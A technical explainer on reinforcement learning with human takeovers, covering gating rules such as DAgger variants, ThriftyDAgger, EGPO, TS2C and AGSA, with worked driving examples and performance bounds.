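# Human Intervention During Reinforcement Learning: How Agents Learn When a Person Can Take Over

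## What does it mean for a person to intervene while an agent is training?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent (a program that controls a car, a robot arm or a character in a game) tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. Without help, it needs a great many tries, some of them dangerous, and it can exploit a badly written reward. In human-intervention methods, a person watches the agent while it learns, takes the controls when they think it necessary, and hands them back afterwards. The agent learns from those takeovers.

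Most of the work concerns simulated driving and robots. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained real robot arms to assemble computer motherboards and fit timing belts while an operator stood by with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller for steering an arm in three dimensions. The arms reached near-perfect success rates within 1 to 2.5 hours. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch within 15 minutes, without any reward. In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) list other ways for a person to take part in training, including grading the agent's behaviour, advising it on actions, stating preferences and giving demonstrations.

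### States, rewards and critics

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) sets out the parts of the standard model of the problem alongside their counterparts in control engineering. At each time step the world is in some state $s$, which for a car would be its position, heading and speed, plus whatever the sensors detect about traffic. The agent chooses an action $a$, such as a steering angle, and the world moves to a next state $s'$, possibly with some randomness. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is its rule for choosing actions, nowadays usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action given the state.

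After each step, the agent receives a reward $r$. Rewards can be sparse. In Luo and colleagues' system, for example, a trained classifier gives a positive reward when the task is complete and zero at every other step. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

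A sparse reward says little about whether steering left just now was a good idea. The critic, or Q-function, fills that gap: it is a network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains the critic by comparing its estimate at one step with its own estimate at the next, pulling $Q(s,a)$ towards

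$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action the policy would choose in $s'$. The value of finishing a task therefore spreads backwards, one step at a time, to the actions that led there. The actor is the policy network, and its training pushes it towards actions that the critic rates highly.

Both networks learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which the training program draws random batches. The program calculates the TD target from $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$ in the same way whether the human or the agent chose $a$, so steps in which a human had control can go into the same buffer as the agent's own.

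### Why copying a person is often not enough

The simplest way to use a person who can already do the task is to record them and train the agent to copy the recording. This is called behaviour cloning (BC). *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2022) defines it as supervised learning on previously recorded expert demonstrations, in which the policy learns to predict the human's action from the state. BC needs no reward or exploration.

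A careful driver stays near the middle of the lane, so a recording of their driving shows almost nothing about what to do near the edge. When a policy cloned from that recording drifts a little, it reaches states it has no data for, does worse there, and drifts further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quantify this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each with a cost of at most 1, and the cloned policy departs from the expert's action with probability $\epsilon$ on the states the expert visits. Then the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\epsilon$. Roughly, the policy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ of the steps that follow. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake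 spoiled only its own step.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects data where the agent actually goes:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy, optionally letting the expert choose some of the actions, and record every state it visits.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action they would have taken.
4. Add the labels to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

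With enough rounds, the extra cost falls to about $uT\epsilon$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon$ is now the error on states that the agent's successive policies visited. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives perfectly from then on. On a wide road, where an expert can undo a bad turn in a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows linearly in $T$. On a road along a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the growth quadratic again.

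Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. Cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of new data, the policy never fell off.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that part of the quadratic penalty comes from the choice of loss function. The logarithmic loss penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. If cloning minimises this loss and the policy uses the same parameters at every time step, the error for a deterministic expert grows only linearly with the length of the task, and does not grow at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range. Without further assumptions, DAgger-style methods cannot do better with the same number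 of expert trajectories.

Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires the learner to match the expert in a very strict sense, which is feasible for discrete choices. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that it is unattainable for deterministic policies with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel or moving a robot's joints. They proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors in execution that are exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than its errors on the training data. This holds even in systems that damp out disturbances by themselves, and for any algorithm that learns from expert recordings alone. Possible remedies include more complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, and expert data that cover a wide enough range of states. *Action Chunking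 and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) pursues both, on the grounds that no change to the learning procedure can remove the problem. The case for gathering data off the expert's usual path is therefore strongest in driving and manipulation, where researchers have mostly used takeovers.

The comparison between interactive learning and behaviour cloning also depends on how the human's effort is measured. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) counted labelled states instead of whole trajectories. They proved that, by this measure, a DAgger variant beats cloning if the expert can recover from mistakes easily and a live label does not take much more effort than a recorded one. On several simulated walking and running tasks, the variant matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

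### The takeover loop

In DAgger, the expert has to say how they would steer while the agent is steering. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that this makes training less safe and probably makes the labels worse, since a driver whose inputs have no immediate effect perceives the controls as lagging. They instead let the human take over completely and demonstrate the correction. Li and Zhang remark that a short stretch of corrective driving could also take a person less effort than labelling each of its states separately.

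Peng, Liu and Zhou's mobile robots run a typical version of the resulting loop, once every 0.2 seconds:

1. The agent receives the state $s$ and proposes an action $a_{\text{agent}}$.
2. The person decides whether to be in control. Write $I = 1$ if they are and $I = 0$ if they are not.
3. If $I = 0$, the robot carries out the agent's action. If $I = 1$, it carries out the human's action $a_{\text{human}}$.
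4. The world moves to $s'$, and the training program stores the step.
5. The program draws a batch of stored steps and updates the critic and the actor.

The actions that reach the world come from a mixture of two policies, the behaviour policy:

$$\pi_b(a \mid s) = (1 - I)\,\pi_{\text{agent}}(a \mid s) + I\,\pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid s).$$

$I$ is the output of the gate, the rule or person that decides who is in control at each step. Papers differ on what the gate depends on. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025), it depends on the state and the action the agent is about to take. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hard switch with a probability of intervening that can depend on the last several states and actions, so it can model a supervisor who steps in after watching the robot make no progress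 for a while.

The formula separates two kinds of human error. A person can intervene at the wrong moment, which is a fault in $I$, or choose bad actions once in control, which is a fault in $\pi_{\text{human}}$. The formula also shows why a smooth training run is weak evidence of the agent's ability. Actions during training come from $\pi_b$, and a vigilant supervisor can keep $\pi_b$ safe even if $\pi_{\text{agent}}$ is very poor. A fair test therefore runs the agent with $I = 0$ throughout.

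### A drifting car

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a car's state is just its distance in metres to the right of the lane centre. Positive actions steer right and negative ones steer left. The agent drives for two steps and drifts, a human steers for two steps, and then the agent resumes.

| Step | State $s$ | Agent's proposal | Human's action | $I$ | Next state $s'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
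| 0 | 0.0 | +0.1 | none | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.3 | +0.1 | none | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | +0.1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | none | 0 | 0.1 |

Peng, Mo and colleagues keep two buffers. Steps 0, 1 and 4 go into the agent's buffer as (state, agent's action, next state). Steps 2 and 3 go into the human buffer, which also stores the human's action, so step 2 becomes (0.8, +0.1, −0.5, 0.6). *OHP-RL* (2026) likewise keeps both actions from a takeover, marks the human's as preferred and the agent's as weak, and adds the reward. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) stores only one action per step, the one the robot carried out, along with the flag $I$. An agent trained on that record can still learn that a human steered −0.5 at 0.8 metres, but not that the human overrode a proposed +0.1. Methods that push the agent away from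 rejected actions need that information.

The next state in step 2 resulted from the human's action. The car moved to 0.6 because the human steered left, and nobody knows where the rejected action, +0.1, would have taken it. Peng and colleagues point out that this rules out ordinary TD learning on the rejected action, since the TD target requires the state that follows it. Trying that action on a real road to find out would defeat the purpose of the takeover.

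Steps 0 and 1 are also awkward because they caused the problem, yet the agent's buffer contains no objection to them. Peng and colleagues treat the absence of a takeover as a sign that the human found the action acceptable, which is reasonable on average but wrong here. Perhaps the supervisor noticed late, or thought 0.3 metres was nothing to worry about.

DAgger would have collected a human label for every state the agent reached. The takeover yields only two labels, at 0.8 and 0.6 metres, and the human was already steering when the car reached the second state. Takeover data start with the agent's mistakes and then show how the human recovers from them. They are much better than a recording of perfect laps, but they don't meet the assumptions of DAgger's guarantee.

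When takeovers are rare, training batches can also contain very few human steps. If a person controls 2% of the steps, a random batch of 256 contains about five of theirs. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for dexterous robot hands, therefore keeps demonstrations and takeovers in a separate buffer and draws half of every batch from it, which in this example raises the number of human steps from about five to 128.

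A supervisor can also block an action without showing a better one. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from a grid world with lava pits. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the human blocks the action, leaves the agent where it was and sends it a large negative reward. The agent learns that the move was bad, but not which move would have been good. For the drifting car, a block at step 2 would rule out +0.1, but the agent would have to discover −0.5 by itself.

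### Two meanings of "proactive"

In the takeover loop, the human acts on their own judgement, without being prompted. Peng and colleagues call this active human involvement, and writers who call the human "proactive" usually mean the same thing. Other work uses "proactive" for an agent that monitors its own uncertainty and asks for help when it is unsure. Peng and colleagues call that passive human involvement, because the person waits for a request. The older machine-learning term "active learning" also describes the learner, which Celemin and colleagues explain chooses which examples to ask its teacher about.

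An agent that asks for help spares its supervisor from constant watching, but it asks only when it detects that something is wrong. If the drifting car were confident in its +0.1, it would not ask. Peng and colleagues give the example of a person sitting in a self-driving car while it trains, who faces serious risk if they cannot take control whenever they want. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a mixed arrangement in which a second learned agent decides when to step in, what correction to make and when to return control, while a human can still take over as a safety backstop.

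In preference learning, a person gives feedback after the agent has acted, by comparing two finished trajectories and saying which is better. In the most common version, the training program fits a reward model to those judgements and then optimises the policy against it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT learned from human feedback in this way. Peng and colleagues count this method as passive too. By the time anyone compares two recordings of the drifting car, it may already have hit the barrier, and the judgement covers the whole drive without identifying the second in which it went wrong. However, the judge does not need to be able to drive, whereas a person who takes over must be able to do the task in real time. People have used preferences to teach a simulated legged robot to move, even though no human could supply the torque for every joint as it moved.

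## When does control pass to the human, and who decides?

The gate sets $I$ at every step of the takeover loop, so it determines which states enter the training data and how much of a person's time training takes. A gate can be a person, a formula or another trained network. Gates that reduce the person's work usually need something else, such as an expert action at every step, a task reward or an automatic test for success, and many real deployments lack these.

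### A person as the gate

DAgger's original gate is a weighted coin. At each step the expert's action goes through with some probability, which shrinks over training, and otherwise the agent's does. Kelly and colleagues objected to the constant switching. Two controllers that are each stable alone can become unstable when control jumps between them, and pilots who sense that they have lost some authority over an aircraft tend to overcorrect. HG-DAgger replaces the coin with a person, who keeps control until they choose to give it up:

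$$I(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \notin \mathcal{P} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the full state of the world and $\mathcal{P}$, the permitted set, contains the states that the supervisor considers safe. Nobody writes $\mathcal{P}$ down, so the supervisor judges whether a state belongs to it and can use information that the agent's sensors miss. In Kelly and colleagues' test car, the driver took over by turning the steering wheel and gave control back by pressing a button. Only the steps taken while the driver was in control became new training data.

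This gate needs no reward, no model of the expert and no threshold, but someone must watch all the time. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that it does not suit tasks in which a person cannot spot danger and react quickly. Any delay or misjudgement by the supervisor also affects when control passes.

Human takeovers can help calibrate an automatic gate. Kelly and colleagues recorded how uncertain the agent was at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of those values to get a threshold. In simulation, the trained agent collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started in states with uncertainty above the threshold as when it started in states below it, and it left the road about 20 times as often. They used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, but suggested that later systems could use it to switch controllers.

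### Disagreement within an ensemble

The uncertainty measure came from Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*. They train several networks, an ensemble, to do the same job. The networks tend to agree in states that resemble the training data and to disagree elsewhere. The agent's action is the ensemble's average, $\bar a(s)$, and the agent keeps control only if two conditions hold:

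$$\sigma^2(s) \le \chi \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert \bar a(s) - a_{\text{expert}} \rVert^2 \le \tau.$$

The doubt rule limits $\sigma^2$, the variance of the networks' proposals. The discrepancy rule limits the distance between the agent's action and the expert's. Suppose the drifting car is 0.8 metres from the lane centre and its five networks propose −0.6, −0.1, +0.1, +0.3 and +0.8. The average is still +0.1, but the variance is 0.21, so a doubt rule with a threshold of 0.1 gives the expert control. If all five had proposed +0.1, the variance would be zero, and only the discrepancy rule could trigger a takeover, by comparing +0.1 with the expert's −0.5.

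Menda and colleagues tested each rule alone on a simulated running robot. When the two rules caused the same loss of performance during shared control, the doubt rule produced a better agent. The researchers found the reason in a simpler task, balancing a pendulum. The discrepancy rule let the agent act in scattered regions where its action happened to match the expert's, and many of those regions were dangerous.

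The doubt rule treats unfamiliar states as risky. This is reasonable if the expert keeps a margin of safety, because the training data will then contain few states close to failure. The rule fails at what Menda and colleagues call bottlenecks, where the expert must regularly pass close to failure to do the task. For example, the state just before a peg enters a hole can be familiar to the agent, so the rule treats it as safe even though the agent may still miss.

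The discrepancy rule also needs the expert's action at every step, even when the agent is driving. *CubeDAgger* (2025) counts this as an advantage, because a person who is already supplying actions does not lose time deciding to intervene. But a human driver would have to keep steering while the car ignores their input, a problem that takeovers avoid. Menda and colleagues leave open how to choose $\chi$ and $\tau$.

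### Novelty, risk and a budget

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, dealt with bottlenecks by adding a separate estimate of risk. Novelty is the variance within an ensemble, as before. For risk, they train a critic $\hat Q_{\mathcal{G}}(s,a)$ to estimate the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal, and define

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat Q_{\mathcal{G}}(s,a).$$

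The robot requests a takeover if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. It resumes control only when its proposed action is close to the human's and risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two risk thresholds prevents control from passing back and forth every few steps.

The supervisor states a budget, for example requests on 1% of steps, and the program sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that 1% of the states the robot has visited lie above each.

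On a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the robot trained with both criteria succeeded on its own in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 49 when either criterion was removed and 57 with a human gate. That supports the claim that novelty alone misses bottlenecks. But the budget limits the number of requests and does little to limit how long each takeover lasts. In successful training episodes, the person made about 44 moves and the robot 60, so the person had control for 42% of the time. The figure was only 17% under the human gate, so the method is a poor way to save effort when an attentive person supervises one robot.

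The case for the automatic gate is stronger when one person supervises several robots. Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger, while participants played a card-matching game between requests. They completed 5.1 with the human gate, which required participants to watch all three robots continuously.

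ThriftyDAgger needs an automatic test of whether the robot has reached its goal. A simulator provides one with no extra work. A real robot may need a camera and a trained classifier, and any classifier mistakes will distort the risk estimate.

Lack of progress is a simpler signal. In Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated arm requests an action from a simulated expert when its performance worsens or has not improved for a set number of steps. The arm has a limited number of requests and must wait between them. On a simple cube-picking task, this rule reached 100% success with half as many requests as asking at every opportunity. However, asking at random times did just as well with slightly fewer requests, so the experiment showed no advantage to tracking progress. The rule also needs a measure of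 progress, such as distance to the goal, which many tasks do not have.

### How likely is the agent's action under the expert's policy?

If the expert is itself a neural network, the gate can read off how probable the expert would find the agent's action. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, built their method, EGPO, around this test:

$$I(s, a_{\text{agent}}) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \pi_{\text{expert}}(a_{\text{agent}} \mid s) \ge \eta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

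The expert never intervenes at $\eta = 0$ and does all the driving at $\eta = 1$. Performance in a driving simulator declined as $\eta$ rose above 0.05, because the agent had too little freedom to explore. Peng, Li and colleagues also tried a hand-written rule that gave the expert control whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the road's edge. It is hard for such a rule to cover every way a car can get into trouble, and agents trained with it completed 57% of test drives, compared with 85% for agents trained with the probability test.

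A human driver cannot report the probability that they would have steered two degrees further left, so Peng, Li and colleagues replaced EGPO's probability test in a preliminary trial with a real person. The person instead pressed a paddle on the steering wheel to take over. The trial therefore tested EGPO's learning method with a human deciding when to intervene. The probability test is still useful in experiments with simulated experts, where it substitutes for that human decision.

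EGPO's gate also depends on how random the expert is. An expert that nearly always chooses the same action in a given state assigns a low probability to every other action, including those that are just as good. When Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) gave EGPO such an expert in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, the gate intervened constantly and the agent learned very little.

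### Why agreement with the expert can hold the agent back

Xue, Peng and colleagues were mainly interested in experts that are mediocre. Their method, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), starts from an analysis of what they call action-based gates, which intervene when the agent acts differently from the expert. They write the general form as

$$I_{\text{action}}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{expert}}}\left[\log \pi_{\text{agent}}(a \mid s)\right] < \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

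The expression is the average log-probability that the agent assigns to the actions the expert might choose. EGPO's test instead uses the probability of the agent's action under the expert's policy, but both measure agreement between the agent and the expert.

Suppose a car is following a slow vehicle. The agent chooses to overtake, but the more cautious expert would stay behind. An action-based gate gives control to the expert because their actions differ, so the car stays behind. If this happens every time, the replay buffer never contains a completed overtake, and the critic has no data from which to learn the value of overtaking, however good the learning algorithm is.

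Their Theorem 3.3 states the limitation formally. Let $J(\pi)$ be the discounted reward that a policy earns on average. With an action-based gate, the mixed behaviour policy $\pi_b$ satisfies

$$\left| J(\pi_b) - J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) \right| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\beta)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{H - \varepsilon}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest reward available in one step, $H$ is the average entropy (randomness) of the expert's choices, and $\beta$ is the intervention rate, with each state weighted by how strongly the two policies disagree there. Whenever the agent has control, the gate ensures that its choices resemble the expert's. Small differences can still lead the car into different states, where further differences accumulate. This accounts for the squared term, much as in the bound for behaviour cloning. The bound limits how much worse the mixture can do than the expert, but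 it also limits how much better it can do, which is a problem if the expert is poor.

TS2C's alternative is a value-based gate:

$$I_{\text{value}}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V^{\pi_{\text{expert}}}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{agent}}}\left[Q^{\pi_{\text{expert}}}(s,a)\right] > \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$V^{\pi_{\text{expert}}}(s)$ is the expected reward if the expert drives from now on. $Q^{\pi_{\text{expert}}}(s,a)$ is the expected reward if the car first takes action $a$ and the expert drives after that. The difference is the expected reward lost by letting the agent choose one action, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest loss the gate allows.

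Suppose, with invented numbers for the overtaking example, that the expert expects a return of 50 from a position behind the slow vehicle and $\varepsilon$ is 1.2. If pulling out has an expected return of 49.5, the shortfall is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the agent keeps control. If pulling out has an expected return of 52, the shortfall is negative and no positive threshold can block it. If the agent instead steers towards a barrier, with an expected return of 30, the shortfall is 20 and the expert takes over. An action-based gate could treat overtaking and steering towards the barrier alike, since the expert would have done neither.

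Theorem 3.4 shows that this extra freedom does not remove the floor under performance:

$$J(\pi_b) \ge J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof is short:

1. The gap between the mixture's return and the expert's equals a discounted sum over the steps the mixture takes. Each term is the gain or loss from that step's action, compared with letting the expert choose.
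2. When the expert has control, the term is zero on average. When the agent has control, it is at least $-\varepsilon$, because otherwise the gate would have intervened.
3. The discounts add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the agent has control for a share $1-\beta$ of the steps.

There is no matching upper bound, because the gate always allows an action that improves on the expert. Xue, Peng and colleagues point out that the guaranteed floor worsens in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$, whereas the action-based floor worsens with its square, 10,000. This comparison makes the value-based gate look somewhat better than it is, because one $\varepsilon$ is a log-probability and the other is an amount of reward. The new floor is also low. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the values used in the driving experiments, the mixture could fall short of the expert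 by up to 120 in discounted reward if the expert rarely intervened, while a car that earned one point at every step would collect only 100.

The experiments support the mechanism more directly than the bounds do. When Xue, Peng and colleagues put an action-based gate into TS2C and changed nothing else, the method did poorly. Intervention rates also differed. Under TS2C the rate dropped soon after the agent began to drive, while under EGPO it stayed high. Their Theorem 3.2 explains why that matters whichever gate is in use. The difference between the states that the mixture visits and those that the agent would visit alone is at most

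$$\frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_b}\left\lVert \pi_{\text{expert}}(\cdot \mid s) - \pi_{\text{agent}}(\cdot \mid s) \right\rVert_1.$$

A low $\beta$ therefore keeps the training data close to what the agent will meet when nobody is there to help.

A value-based gate still depends on the expert, because $Q^{\pi_{\text{expert}}}$ assumes that the expert takes over after a single action. An overtake requires many actions in a row, and a cautious expert would abandon it halfway. The gate therefore scores pulling out by what would happen if the expert drove from there. If the expert drives badly in the overtaking lane, the gate can block an overtake that the agent would have completed.

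TS2C has to estimate these values. The expert first drives for 50,000 steps with random noise added to its actions, and an ensemble of ten critics learns from the data. During training, the expert takes over if the critics' average estimate of the value lost by letting the agent act is too high, or if the critics disagree too much. The second condition guards against trusting the critics in unfamiliar states. The method requires a task reward and an expert who can supply an action in every state. For a human expert, the preparation alone would be demanding, because 50,000 steps is almost three hours of driving with noise deliberately added to the controls, at the rate Peng, Li and colleagues give for the same simulator.

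### A gate trained on human judgements

In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan tried to get a far-sighted gate without a task reward. They first show two simpler gates failing in a simulated drive. An ensemble-based gate missed a step at which the car was pointing the wrong way, because dangerous places stop looking unfamiliar after a few visits. Its threshold also had to be tuned for each task, with chosen values ranging from 0.01 to 0.1. A network trained to imitate people's takeovers signaled for one at a safe step, probably because the people had been overcautious near hazards.

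Their method, AGSA, trains two agents. The gating agent chooses between human and agent control, and the learning agent learns the task. The gating agent has its own critic, $Q_g$, and calls the human whenever

$$Q_g(s, 1) > Q_g(s, 0),$$

where 1 means human control and 0 means agent control. When it calls, the person does three things:

1. They judge whether the state really did call for a takeover. This gives a signal $I(s)$, which in AGSA's notation is a verdict on the gate's request and not the gate's output.
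2. They control the car or robot for a fixed number of steps, four in the main experiments.
3. They say whether this takeover went better or worse than their previous one, or about the same.

The comparisons train a reward model $r_\psi$ through the Bradley–Terry formula, which is standard in preference learning. For takeovers $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$, the model's probability that the person prefers $\sigma$ is

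$$P(\sigma \succ \sigma') = \frac{\exp \sum_{\sigma} r_\psi(s,a)}{\exp \sum_{\sigma} r_\psi(s,a) + \exp \sum_{\sigma'} r_\psi(s,a)}.$$

The gating agent's reward combines the verdict on its request with a small multiple of $r_\psi$. Because $Q_g$ estimates long-run reward, the gate can learn to call early enough for the takeover to succeed. If a person handles a takeover badly and then ranks it low, that is also useful information.

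The learning agent receives a reward of −1 on the step just before each takeover and 0 on its other steps. It never trains on the human's actions, so its experience stops when the human takes over and resumes somewhere else afterwards. A clumsy correction can leave the car in a bad position, but the agent will not copy it. The agent will not copy good corrections either, so it has to learn for itself how to avoid the next −1.

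Xue, An and Yan prove two performance bounds. Both depend on $\varepsilon_r$, the largest difference between the learned reward and the true one over all states and actions:

$$J(\pi_b) \ge \max\{J(\pi_{\text{human}}), J(\pi_{\text{agent}})\} - \frac{2\varepsilon_r}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge J(\pi_{\text{human}}) - \frac{4\varepsilon_r}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The first inequality means that the mixture does almost as well as the better of the human and the agent, so a weak human should not lower its performance much. The second means that $\tilde\pi$, the best possible policy under the −1 and 0 rewards, does almost as well as the human.

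"Almost" is accurate only if $\varepsilon_r$ is tiny. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can earn more than 100, so the bound on the mixture becomes uninformative once $\varepsilon_r$ reaches 0.005, and the bound on the learning agent once it reaches 0.0025. The error may not be that small everywhere, because the reward model learns only from human takeovers, and Xue, An and Yan report that it generalises poorly to the actions the learning agent tends to take. They give this as the reason for not training the learning agent on $r_\psi$ directly.

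AGSA requires less attention than a human gate, and in a driving study with real participants, people were involved in about 40% of the steps. But it relies on their verdicts and comparisons being accurate even when their driving is not. That is plausible, since recognising a bad takeover is easier than performing a good one. In the experiments with simulated people, though, the program computed the verdicts from an expert's value function and the comparisons from the true reward, neither of which is available in a real deployment. A real deployment also needs a person who can take control at short notice after paying attention to something else. Participants in the driving study could pause the simulator, which a passenger in a moving car cannot do.

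### Asking for help when stuck

When a robot has pushed an object off the table, it needs someone to pick the object up rather than give a demonstration. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, call such a state irreversible, meaning that the robot cannot get back to where it started on its own. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the current state is reversible. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the robot stops and requests a reset.

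The person resets the scene and labels some of the states the robot has passed through. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person only has to find where the irreversible states begin. PAINT does this by binary search. The person labels the middle state of the recording, which settles the labels for one half, and the search repeats on the other half. A recording of 30,000 steps takes about 15 labels. The labels train the classifier and also change the agent's critic, which assigns any action leading to an irreversible state a value lower than any the task's rewards can produce.

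On simulated object-manipulation tasks, a robot using PAINT needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods, and no one had to watch in between. But PAINT detects an irreversible state only after the robot has entered it, which is acceptable when a robot drops a cube but too late when a car crashes. It also needs someone who can tell from a recording whether the robot could have recovered, and it assumes that doing the task well never requires an irreversible step, which is false for cutting, gluing or cooking.

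### Handing the supervisor's job to a learned scheduler

In HIL-SERL, the system with which Luo and colleagues trained arms to assemble motherboards, an operator manages every takeover. *UniIntervene++* hands most of that work to a scheduler that learns alongside the robot. At each decision point the scheduler chooses one of three controllers:

- The agent, which runs its current policy for a limited time.
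- Trajectory correction, which steers the arm back to a point on a recorded successful demonstration.
- CodePolicy, a programmed plan made of movements, grasps and pauses, which uses estimates of where the objects are.

The scheduler estimates the long-run value of each available controller and picks the one with the highest estimate. Its reward is the task reward minus penalties for using either form of assistance and for letting any controller run too long. As the agent improves, these penalties lead the scheduler to choose assistance less often, and control shifts to the agent.

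A scheduler that finds a reliable assistant early on could keep choosing it and never test whether the agent has caught up. *UniIntervene++* therefore reserves regular periods when the agent must work alone. These periods grow longer if the agent makes enough progress along the demonstrated path several times in a row without straying too far, and shrink if it strays or triggers a safety stop. In a ring-transfer task, the agent's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its solo success rate rose from zero to 88%.

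Across five real manipulation tasks, a controller other than the agent was in charge for 56% of training steps, and it was almost always automatic. A human had control for 0.77% of steps, compared with 54% under HIL-SERL. The 0.77% covers only steps in which the person was steering, not the time someone must spend watching to use the safety override.

Much of the operator's effort now goes into preparation. The scheduler needs a task reward, successful demonstrations, reliable estimates of object positions and a plan that someone has programmed for each task. When the researchers removed CodePolicy and allowed no human corrections, the final success rate fell to zero on both tasks they tested, the same as with no assistance.

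## How can an agent learn from takeovers when it is given no reward?

A takeover shows the agent what the human did and which proposed action they rejected. Steps the human left alone seem tolerable, but the drifting car's last step before the takeover, +0.1 at 0.3 metres, is ambiguous because the human allowed it even though it led directly to the situation that prompted the takeover.

Reward-free methods differ mainly in how they treat the steps just before a takeover and in whether they rely on the human's actions, timing, or both.

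### Copying the correction

HG-DAgger (Kelly and colleagues) trains the agent to imitate only the steps the human controlled. The drifting car would learn how to return from the edge of the lane, but nothing would discourage it from going there. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample in which a policy imitates the expert's recoveries perfectly and still does badly at avoiding takeovers.

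Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, keep the agent's steps as well. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), draws half of every training batch from the human's steps and half from the agent's, and clones both:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_{\text{human}}}\lVert \pi_\theta(s)-a\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_{\text{agent}}}\lVert \pi_\theta(s)-a\rVert^2.$$

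If the human controlled one step in ten, each of their steps counts nine times as much as one of the agent's. The extra weight makes sense for robot arms because people tend to step in at bottlenecks, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine, and return control once the arm is past them. Including the agent's own steps in training keeps the retrained policy close to the old one. Without them, the new policy might make new mistakes in states the corrections don't cover.

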